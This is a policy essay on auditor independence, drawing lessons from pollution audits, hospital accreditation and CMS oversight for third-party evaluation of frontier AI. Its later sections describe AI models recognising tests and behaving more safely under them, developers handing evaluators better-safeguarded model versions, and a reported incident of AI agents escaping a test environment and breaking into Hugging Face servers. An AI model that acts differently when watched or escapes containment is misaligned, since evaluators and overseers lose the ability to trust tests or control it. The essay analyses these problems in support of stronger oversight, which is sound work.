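| Rotation | Auditors still want to please the next client | Each new auditor has to learn how the client works |
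| Ban on consulting for clients | Auditors still depend on audit fees | Auditors lose income, and clients lose informed advice |
| Payment by buyers | Buyers may not want bad news about a supplier they need | Buyers pay for information that their competitors can use |
| Payment by insurers | Insurers have little reason to care about uninsured harm | Higher premiums |

Rotation is popular because it leaves the rest of the market alone, but that also means a client can replace one lenient auditor with another. Gujarat's old system already forced plants to change auditors after three years, and a pass was still almost worthless. Rotating individual auditors may be more useful than rotating firms, since the supply-chain study found a difference when the same people returned. It would also be cheaper, because the firm could keep its records and its knowledge of the client.

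Banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit addresses a conflict of interest, since the consulting can be worth more than the audit fee. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports that 44 per cent of the Gujarat plants under the old system hired an environmental consultant in 2010, paying about 34,000 rupees on average, while the average audit cost about 23,000. Auditors competed for this consulting work, and an auditor who hopes to win it has a reason to be lenient. Hospital accreditors with consulting arms may face a similar temptation. US law already limits the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. However, plants under Gujarat's new rules could still hire consultants, and reporting there improved anyway, so a ban may be less important than assignment and back-checks.

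Buyers and insurers have a reason to pay for good audits because they lose money if an audit is wrong, but an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose an AI developer has $500 million of liability cover, and an accident could do $50 billion of damage. The insurer would lose no more from that accident than from one that did $500 million of damage, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would only make the larger accident less severe. Insurers could still usefully pay for audits that address smaller and more common harms, for which they also have enough claims data to learn which auditors are good.

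Having a regulator assign the auditor stops clients from shopping around more directly than any other remedy, but it would be hard to copy for AI. In Gujarat, 42 auditing firms worked at the plants in the first year, and most of them could do the same job. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of private AI evaluators, many of which focus on particular risks. A regulator can't sensibly choose at random between a group that specialises in biological weapons and one that specialises in hacking. It could choose the auditor itself, or let the developer choose from a short list, but then it would need enough expertise to choose well, and companies would have a reason to lobby it.

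### Could reputation be enough?

Defenders of the usual arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, can reply that credibility is all an auditor has to sell. People will eventually stop believing the reports of an auditor that passes everybody, so good auditors should win in the end without a regulator's help.

There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat's old market. Duflo and colleagues could measure the accuracy of 17 auditing firms there. Some reported pollution accurately, while the worst understated it by about 1.5 standard deviations. Plants seemed to pay accurate auditors more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms the difference could easily be due to chance. Plants with the more accurate auditor also received about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties, even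 when compared with plants that had polluted similarly in the past. Perhaps cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

So reputation can keep some honest auditors in business, but it didn't make most auditors honest, since 15 of the 17 firms understated pollution on average. This happened under conditions that favoured reputation, as the head of the regulator said the agency could tell good auditors from bad ones. But heavily polluting plants had no use for a good auditor, and the law required only a certified one.

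Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large firms, which have more to lose. They doubt it is enough even there, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. AI evaluation has few firms and a lot of public attention, which should help. But a reputation for accuracy depends on people finding out when an auditor is wrong. An auditor who wrongly clears an AI developer's protections against a rare catastrophe could keep their reputation intact for decades.

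### Who pays for AI evaluations

AI developers mostly test their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its testing. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments.

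These figures depend on what evaluators and funders disclose, so the mapping may have missed some financial ties. The count also treats a quick test and a month of expert work as one evaluation each. It shows how little outside work developers report, but not whether the results were biased.

Developers also decide whom to invite. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluators as short of money, staff and information, dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, and sometimes working to extremely tight deadlines. The new Illinois law leaves the choice with the developer too. It requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party" for its audit (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although AI developers and their auditors will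 work under much closer public scrutiny than textile plants did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would approve evaluators and fund them. Like Gujarat's central pool, it would keep evaluators from depending on developers for money. Unless the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators and repeated some of their tests, it would leave out the parts of the Gujarat package that probably made the pool work.

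### The evaluators' own rules

Some evaluators have tried to set their own standards. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations, in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

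In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developers, have no other significant business with them and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
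- Each developer should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators should be confident that their funding would survive such results.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

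The letter doesn't say who should choose the evaluators, and it allows developers to pay them. A ban on rewards that depend on findings helps less than it might seem to, because the most important reward is often the next contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for four more years. If an adverse finding raises the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, reporting it costs the auditor on average

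0.3 × 4 × $200,000 = $240,000,

which is more than the whole profit on this year's audit, even though this year's fee is fixed. The condition about secure funding addresses this problem, but the letter leaves open how to meet it. A central pool would be one way.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's twelve members are independent at all. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that audited those companies. One of the Forum's members is METR, a non-profit evaluator. Bak-Coleman borrows METR's test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would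 trust the assessment materially less.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then read it and published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard has large gaps:

- **Jobs.** The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't ask about job offers or recent employment. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer to the question was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
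- **Competitors.** AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation, but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in 2026. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften a report for fear that the developer won't invite it back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.

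The criticism of the checklist is convincing, and the Forum could fix many of the problems by adding a few questions. But AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover job talks without a specific question. Bak-Coleman's source for the METR case is the disclosure section of METR's report, so readers could take the conflict into account. In its letter, the Forum describes AEF-1 as one example of the terms needed and says far more work is necessary.

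The argument about charities is harder to judge, because Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but not that they changed any result, and there are no back-checks of AI evaluations like those in Gujarat. It also isn't clear which way the charities' funding would bias results. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring results, while a charity that exists to prevent AI disasters might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman would reply that public trust matters too, and that the public has good reason to distrust evaluators with so many ties to the industry. This seems right, and it is a reason to want funding from sources without those ties even if every current evaluator is honest.

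### Access and jobs

The payment remedies were designed for auditors who work for fees. Many AI evaluators are non-profits, and access to unreleased models and internal records may matter more to them than any fee. An evaluator funded entirely from a central pool would still have nothing to evaluate if developers refused it access. In Gujarat, plants couldn't reject an auditor they disliked, because the regulator's rules determined which auditor they used. An AI scheme would need a similar rule that gives the chosen evaluator a right of access and prevents the developer from withdrawing access because of an unwelcome report.

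Job moves between evaluators and developers are a harder problem, because developers employ many of the people who understand these models and can offer evaluators much higher salaries. A scheme could bar evaluators from joining a company for two years after assessing it, or from assessing a former employer for the same period. Such strict rules would exclude many of the most capable people from a field already short of them. A less restrictive first step would be to take anyone discussing a job with a developer off that developer's evaluation. This would usually remove one person from the evaluation, and it would have covered the case at METR.

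## Deciding how auditors look and guarding against gaming

An auditor with every reason to be honest can still miss a hazard, because staff clear it away before the visit or the company doesn't give the auditor access to it. A scheme's designer must decide how much warning to give, how often to send auditors, how skilled they must be and what they may see. Most of the evidence on warning and frequency comes from hospitals. AI adds a further problem, because a model may be able to detect when it is being tested.

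### Fewer deaths while surveyors are in the building

The Joint Commission visits American hospitals without warning, usually every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at U.S. hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients did better during these visits. The study used the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, for 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. For each hospital, it compared patients admitted in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

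Of the 244,787 admissions in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of about 1.46 million admissions in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That would mean about 290 fewer deaths in the survey weeks, with a plausible range of about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals the gap was larger, with death rates of 5.93 per cent in survey weeks and 6.41 per cent in the surrounding weeks.

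The usual selection effect can't explain the fall in deaths, because the study compares each hospital with itself a few weeks apart. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. The researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes they found with the shuffled dates.

The researchers think doctors and nurses were more vigilant because they knew someone was watching. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares this to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. Another possibility is that staff followed the accreditor's standards more closely, for example by washing their hands. But the study found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a common hospital bacterium, or in its other measures of patient safety. This counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. Deaths fell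 by less than 2 per cent, and a change that small would be hard to detect in rarer events.

The number of admissions and the mix of patients hardly changed, which suggests that hospitals also weren't putting off their riskiest patients until the surveyors left. Extra staffing is harder to rule out. A manager who hears that surveyors have arrived may cancel meetings and send senior doctors to the wards, and admission records wouldn't show it. Arora, an outside expert quoted by The Rheumatologist, was also unsure whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or something else was going on.

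Whatever the cause, the benefit faded soon after the surveyors left. A fall of 0.12 points in one week lowers average mortality over the 80 to 160 weeks between surveys by only about 0.001 points. The finding is more useful as a warning to auditors that, even when nobody expects them, the care they see may be slightly better than the care patients normally get.

### The Danish trial of surprise visits

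Denmark's hospital accreditor took part in a randomised trial to find out whether surprise visits reveal more problems. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, gave each of 23 public hospitals a date for a meeting between surveyors and managers. All the hospitals assumed the survey would take place in the two days before the meeting. It did at 11 of them, but the surveyors arrived at the other 12 about three months early.

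Teams of one doctor and one nurse judged each department on 113 indicators. They found shortcomings in 4.0 per cent of their judgements on unannounced visits and 3.5 per cent on announced ones. In the main analysis, the rate was 0.6 percentage points higher on unannounced visits, with a confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

The researchers had expected surprise visits to double the rate of shortcomings found, from 5 to 10 per cent, and the trial's results make a difference that large very unlikely. But they don't show that surprise is useless, because announced visits found so few problems that an extra 2.5 percentage points would mean about 70 per cent more of them. The trial was also less precise than planned, because judgements within the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed.

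A bigger weakness is that the hospitals had little reason to prepare. Before the trial, everyone agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that accreditation took time away from patients, so managers who expected a visit may have decided not to prepare for it. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumours that this happened but could not confirm them. If the hospitals with announced visits didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals and would find no difference even if surprise visits work well elsewhere.

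By contrast, a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes indicated that more organisations would fail a survey at short notice than had failed their previous one, according to Ehlers and colleagues. The pilot was a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the Danish trial.

### Why the two hospital studies don't conflict

The American study and the Danish trial made different comparisons, which could explain why the first seems to show that surprise visits change behaviour and the second that surprise makes no difference. In the American study, Barnett and colleagues compared weeks when surveyors were present with weeks when they were absent. In the Danish trial, surveyors were present in both groups, so any effect of being watched would have raised both scores and cancelled out.

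Suppose a hospital normally complies with 90 per cent of the standards, being watched adds four percentage points, and preparing for a visit adds three more. Surveyors would record 94 per cent on a surprise visit and 97 per cent on an announced one, or 94 per cent on both if the hospital didn't prepare. Neither kind of visit would show the normal 90 per cent.

Unannounced visits therefore stop staff from preparing, but staff can still react once the auditor arrives. To see normal practice, auditors also need evidence of what staff do when they don't know anyone is looking, which can come from old records, electronic logs or undercover patients like those used in Tanzania.

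The American surveys also had much higher stakes, since a hospital that did badly could lose its accreditation. Surprise probably matters most in schemes like that, where organisations have a strong reason to prepare. Unannounced visits also seem to cause few practical problems. The Danish surveyors had no trouble finding the staff and records they needed, and reported that hospital staff reacted well. These studies make a reasonable case for unannounced visits, although neither shows that they find many more hazards.

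### What happens between visits

Preparing for a visit makes a hospital safer only if the improvement lasts.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2014) followed a private hospital in Abu Dhabi for a year before its first survey by Joint Commission International and for three years afterwards. Each month, doctors checked a random 24 per cent of patient records against 23 measures, such as whether staff had marked the site of an operation. Before the survey, average compliance rose by 2.19 percentage points each month. It dropped by 3.95 points straight after the survey.

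The paper also describes a decrease of 2.16 points a month over the following three years, which would have been a disaster, because 36 months at that rate would wipe out 78 points. But this misreads the paper's own model. As the same researchers explain in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015), the figure is the change in the trend from before the survey to after it. The later trend was therefore

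2.19 − 2.16 = +0.03 points a month,

which is almost flat. Compliance settled about 20 points above its original level. The same distinction applies to the 48 per cent of measures at this hospital on which accreditation had a "negative effect" on the later trend. Most of them had been rising quickly and then levelled off, as any percentage must when it gets close to 100.

This is encouraging for accreditation, but most of the improvement was in record-keeping and routine checks. Some of the steepest rises were in completed consent forms for anaesthesia, repeat assessments of pain and the pause in which a surgical team confirms it has the right patient. Rates of surgical infections, MRSA infections and deaths did not change significantly before or after the survey, though a single 150-bed hospital has too few of these events to reveal a modest benefit. Devkaran also worked on quality and safety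 for the group that owned the hospital.

A later study, *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, found even less sign of a slump. It followed a 650-bed public hospital in Abu Dhabi through surveys in 2008, 2011 and 2014. Average compliance was 89.2 per cent before the first survey and 95.2, 96.3 and 97.4 per cent in the periods after each one. None of the immediate changes after a survey was statistically significant. Scores didn't rise shortly before the second and third surveys, as they should have if the hospital had relaxed between visits and crammed before the next. Neither study had a comparison hospital, so the higher level might have lasted for other reasons.

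How often auditors should visit therefore depends on how quickly the hazard can change. A hospital's routines may last for years, but a broken alarm or an understaffed night shift can start and end between visits. If auditors visit at a random time once every three years, a problem that lasts two months has a one in 18 chance of coinciding with the visit. If they visit at a random time in every six-month period, the chance is one in three. If the date is fixed and known, the chance may be close to zero, because managers can fix the problem that week.

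When visits are predictable, an organisation can also work out which months count. Joint Commission International asks hospitals for a four-month record of compliance before the survey. This rewards them for starting early and means that a week of preparation isn't enough, but it doesn't cover the other 32 months of a three-year cycle. An accreditor could instead ask for records from several months that it chooses after they have passed.

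### Would another auditor have found the same?

A well-timed visit is of little use if its result depends on which auditors carry it out. In the supply-chain audits described earlier, better-trained teams reported more violations. Ehlers and colleagues accept that their surveyors' judgements were inevitably somewhat subjective, although all nine had experience, attended a two-day seminar and used a tool designed to standardise their work. Some surveyors expected surprise visits to find more problems, and others expected the opposite. The researchers assigned surveyors to teams at random to make these expectations less likely to favour one group.

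The trial couldn't measure how well the surveyors agreed, because only one team judged each hospital. A bad score could have meant a bad hospital or a strict team. To tell which, an accreditor would have to send different teams to the same site within a short time and keep them from sharing their findings.

Even then, a high rate of agreement can mislead when almost everyone passes. Suppose two surveyors each pass 96 per cent of items, about the rate in Denmark, but choose which items to fail at random. They would agree on

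0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 92 per cent

of items without having looked at any of them. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. If the two surveyors really agreed on 94 per cent of items, kappa would be about 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An accreditor could truthfully advertise 94 per cent agreement although its surveyors rarely agreed about which items were unsafe.

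Skill probably matters more in AI evaluation than in most hospital surveys. Anyone who opens a cupboard can see a misplaced vial of potassium, but a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may appear only when a tester gives it the right tools and instructions, so an unskilled tester will tend to conclude that the model is safe. AI evaluation methods are also less settled than hospital survey methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science.

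### Staging a visit and recognising a test

Staging what an auditor sees, such as by moving the potassium vials for a day, takes effort each time and usually requires several people, any of whom might tell the auditor. Staging is harder when the visit is a surprise.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, by contrast, relied on software that detected official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the company had installed it in its diesel cars. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

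Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test, so the cars passed without anyone having to prepare them. A surprise test wouldn't have helped, and neither would more tests, a better-trained technician or a laboratory that Volkswagen didn't pay. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The general remedy is to measure the product in normal use or to look inside it for whatever recognises the test.

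An AI developer could game an audit by giving evaluators a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers or staff use. It could also deliberately train a model to behave better under test, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to do. With AI there is a third possibility, that a model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model can tell testing from real use and adapts its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. Developers report in their system cards that newer models more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, but auditors can't tell from the test whether it did.

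The error could be large. If a model does something dangerous in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and does nothing dangerous in those, evaluators would expect to see two dangerous actions in 1,000 test tasks instead of 20. Running a million tasks would give them a very precise estimate of 0.2 per cent, which would still be ten times too low.

The remedies resemble those for cars. Evaluators can study records of what the model did in ordinary work, the equivalent of a road test. They can also look inside the model, and Apollo Research argues that this requires deeper access, including to its internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about models that deliberately underperform comes from reading it. Neither remedy is as dependable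 as driving a car with a sensor on its exhaust. A model has few chances to do something catastrophic in ordinary work, and researchers can't yet read its internal workings as reliably as an engineer can read a car's software.

### What evaluators of AI models get to see

Most outside evaluators have had far less access than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. They usually learn little about how the developer trained and tested the model, often can't verify what they learn, and have only days to work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

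Evaluators who get no access before release are even worse off. They have to test the public product, where safeguards can hide what the model is capable of and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests. They also can't discover a dangerous ability until after the model has been released to the public.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access before release. These differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade the audit as a whole.

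| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

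Even the first level can be informative if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since evaluators can then learn what a criminal might achieve after getting past the safeguards. More access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that nobody detects. It can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators with more time can find mistakes in their tests and run the tests again.

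A developer might hesitate to give evaluators access because they could leak trade secrets, carry ideas to a competitor or misuse a model that has no safeguards, and because its staff would have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file opened. This is convincing for documents but less so for the files that make up the model, because a company can't undo their theft. Evaluators could instead analyse the model through a controlled interface, without ever holding a copy of those files.

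A secure enclave, a protected computing environment, goes further by letting an evaluator run agreed tests without either side revealing everything to the other. On the website of the auditing non-profit AVERI, Carly Tryens described such an enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools still need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

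It would help to know how much auditors' level of access affects what they find. A developer could give two equally skilled teams the same model for the same length of time, one team with black-box access and the other with white-box access, and publish what each team found.

### Evaluators inside the company

Better access to a finished model won't reveal everything that matters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

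In September 2026, several AI companies promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators start with three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. The assessment would be continuous, and evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

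The hospital evidence gives some support to keeping an evaluator permanently on site. A permanent evaluator doesn't have to choose between announced and surprise visits, and can see a problem that lasts only a few weeks. If people take more care while someone is watching, a permanent evaluator might prolong the effect. But staff may get used to the evaluator, who may also become less critical of them. In supply chains, auditors who returned to a factory reported slightly fewer violations, and an evaluator who sees the same engineers every day has more opportunity to become sympathetic.

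Embedded evaluators may also get less access than companies promised. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The arrangement could still meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, which were separate from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it does, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

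Access also isn't the same as evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An evaluator could have a million documents and still not know which ones matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. This would give evaluators a reason to ask for particular records, and readers could see which claims they had been unable to check. Apollo Research has an interest in the matter because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the proposal would make its own work easier to judge. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to disclose what access they had, so that readers can tell whether a claim was thoroughly tested or couldn't be tested at all.

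### When staff talk to evaluators

Some of the most useful evidence is what employees know. An engineer may know that a monitoring system has been switched off for weeks, or which document an evaluator should ask for. Whether the engineer tells the evaluator depends partly on how the developer treated the last employee who did.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak, however, said the reason given for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job.

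Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

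Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to protect some of the information, since investigating the company wouldn't entitle METR to every secret. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because they don't know what they are allowed to share.

A company could reduce this problem by agreeing on written rules with the evaluator before the work starts. The rules would list the few subjects that staff may not discuss, let them talk freely about everything else, and protect them from punishment for doing so in good faith. Someone other than the employee's manager could settle disagreements over whether to release a document. Evaluators could also choose whom to interview and speak to them in private, as a hospital surveyor might choose to ask a night nurse where the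 ward keeps its potassium.

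## Checking the auditors' own work

In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors by repeating a sample of their measurements. Most schemes supervise auditors in other ways, and some hardly supervise them.

| Method | What the supervisor can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether the auditor is qualified | A qualified auditor who skips the work |
| Approval by an accreditation body | Whether the auditing firm has good procedures and enough independence | A firm that ignores its procedures on ordinary days |
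| Repeat inspection of a sample | Whether a second team finds the same faults | Faults that both teams overlook |
| Review of audit files | Whether the auditor gathered enough evidence | Evidence that the auditor or the client made up |
| Liability for negligent certificates | Whether the auditor was careless in a case that caused harm | Carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone |

### How often hospital accreditors missed serious faults

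Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can show this by passing a state inspection or by gaining accreditation from an approved private body, and about 82 per cent use accreditation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, used to check the accreditors by having state inspectors survey some hospitals again within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found.

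CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) contains the latest results. In the year to September 2019, inspectors resurveyed 99 accredited hospitals and found serious faults at 48. A serious fault is one that substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangers patients. The accreditor had missed at least one such fault at 42 of the 48 hospitals. In the following five months, inspectors found serious faults at 19 of 40 hospitals, and accreditors had missed at least one at 18. CMS then suspended the repeat surveys because of the pandemic.

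CMS divides the number of hospitals with a missed fault by the number of repeat surveys, which gives 42 per cent for 2019 and 45 per cent for the part-year that followed. This "disparity rate" can be misleading, because an accreditor can't miss faults at a place that has none. The last column below uses CMS's 2019 figures to show how often accreditors missed faults at places that had them.

| Type of facility | Repeat surveys | Inspectors found serious faults | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Share of faulty facilities with a miss |
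|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Among facilities that had faults, accreditors missed faults at the same share of home health agencies as hospitals. They did five times better at home health agencies by the official measure mainly because these agencies treat people at home, so they have no building for inspectors to find fault with.

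CMS warns that a high disparity rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work. Some faults may have appeared after the accreditor left. That is unlikely to explain most of the result, because many of the faults concerned the building, and problems such as a missing fire barrier don't often develop within two months. In 2019, inspectors resurveyed 88 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found that it had missed faults in the physical environment at 23 per cent of them and in other areas of health and safety at 31 per cent.

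A more serious problem is that nobody knows how often two teams of state inspectors would disagree with each other. Suppose that any competent team notices a given serious fault 60 per cent of the time, and that inspectors find three such faults at a hospital. The chance that an equally competent accreditor missed at least one of the three is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent.

So the accreditors may have been no worse than the inspectors. Even then, the system would still be at fault, because patients would be relying on surveys that often miss serious problems.

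The Joint Commission carried out 913 hospital surveys for Medicare in the year to September 2021 and denied accreditation four times. Because denials are so rare, a patient learns very little from hearing that a hospital is accredited. The low number does not prove that the Commission is lenient, since hospitals can usually keep their accreditation by correcting faults.

### Watching surveyors instead of repeating their surveys

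In February 2024, CMS proposed a rule to tighten its control of accreditors. It published the final version on 16 June 2026, and the rule takes effect a year later. CMS acted partly because some accreditors warned facilities that a survey was coming or let them choose periods when no survey would occur, and because some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare removed them for breaking its conditions (CMS, 2026).

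The rule also ends the repeat surveys. CMS had proposed to keep them and add a second method, in which observers accompany the accreditor's surveyors and judge how they work. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) explains that CMS adopted only the second method. Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted the repeat surveys phased out or abandoned. They argued that two full surveys within 60 days burdened facilities, and that comparing visits on different dates was unfair to accreditors.

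Watching accreditors work can reveal things that repeating their survey can't. During 30 pilot surveys in 2018 and 2019, observers saw accreditors' teams stick to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. The teams worked through yes-or-no questions and sometimes accepted a staff member's word that the facility complied. These habits could explain many of the missed faults.

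But the new measure records whether surveyors examined what they should have, not whether they reached the right answer. If surveyors should examine 100 requirements and observers see them examine 75, the accreditor's "process disparity rate" is 25 per cent. A team that examined all 100 but overlooked a locked fire exit would get a rate of zero, the best possible, unless the observers noticed the exit and marked the team down for it.

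Surveyors may also work harder with an observer beside them, much as hospital staff seem to take more care when surveyors are in the building. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to the observed surveys. It found that the same surveyors seldom reappeared, which eases that worry but doesn't show whether surveyors behave differently when observed. During the pilots, accreditors knew which surveys CMS would observe. The rule requires observations to be unannounced, but CMS says it may have to be flexible because the two teams are hard to coordinate.

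CMS has therefore given up the closest thing in American health care to Gujarat's back-checks. The repeat surveys reached only about 3 per cent of accredited hospitals a year, so keeping them alongside the observers would have burdened few hospitals. State inspectors will still investigate complaints and may find some of the faults that accreditors miss, but only at hospitals where somebody has already noticed a problem.

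The rule is stronger on consulting. Several accreditors sell advice, including mock surveys, to the hospitals they accredit. An accreditor would embarrass itself by failing a hospital it had coached, and a hospital may reasonably suspect that buying the advice will help it pass. CMS began to investigate after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the problem in 2017. Under the final rule, accreditors can't sell such advice before a facility's first survey, in the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation period, or in response to a complaint about the facility, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. They can still sell it during the other two years of the cycle, so the rule will reduce the conflict of interest but not eliminate it. Accreditors that perform badly will also have to submit a plan of correction, which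 CMS will publish.

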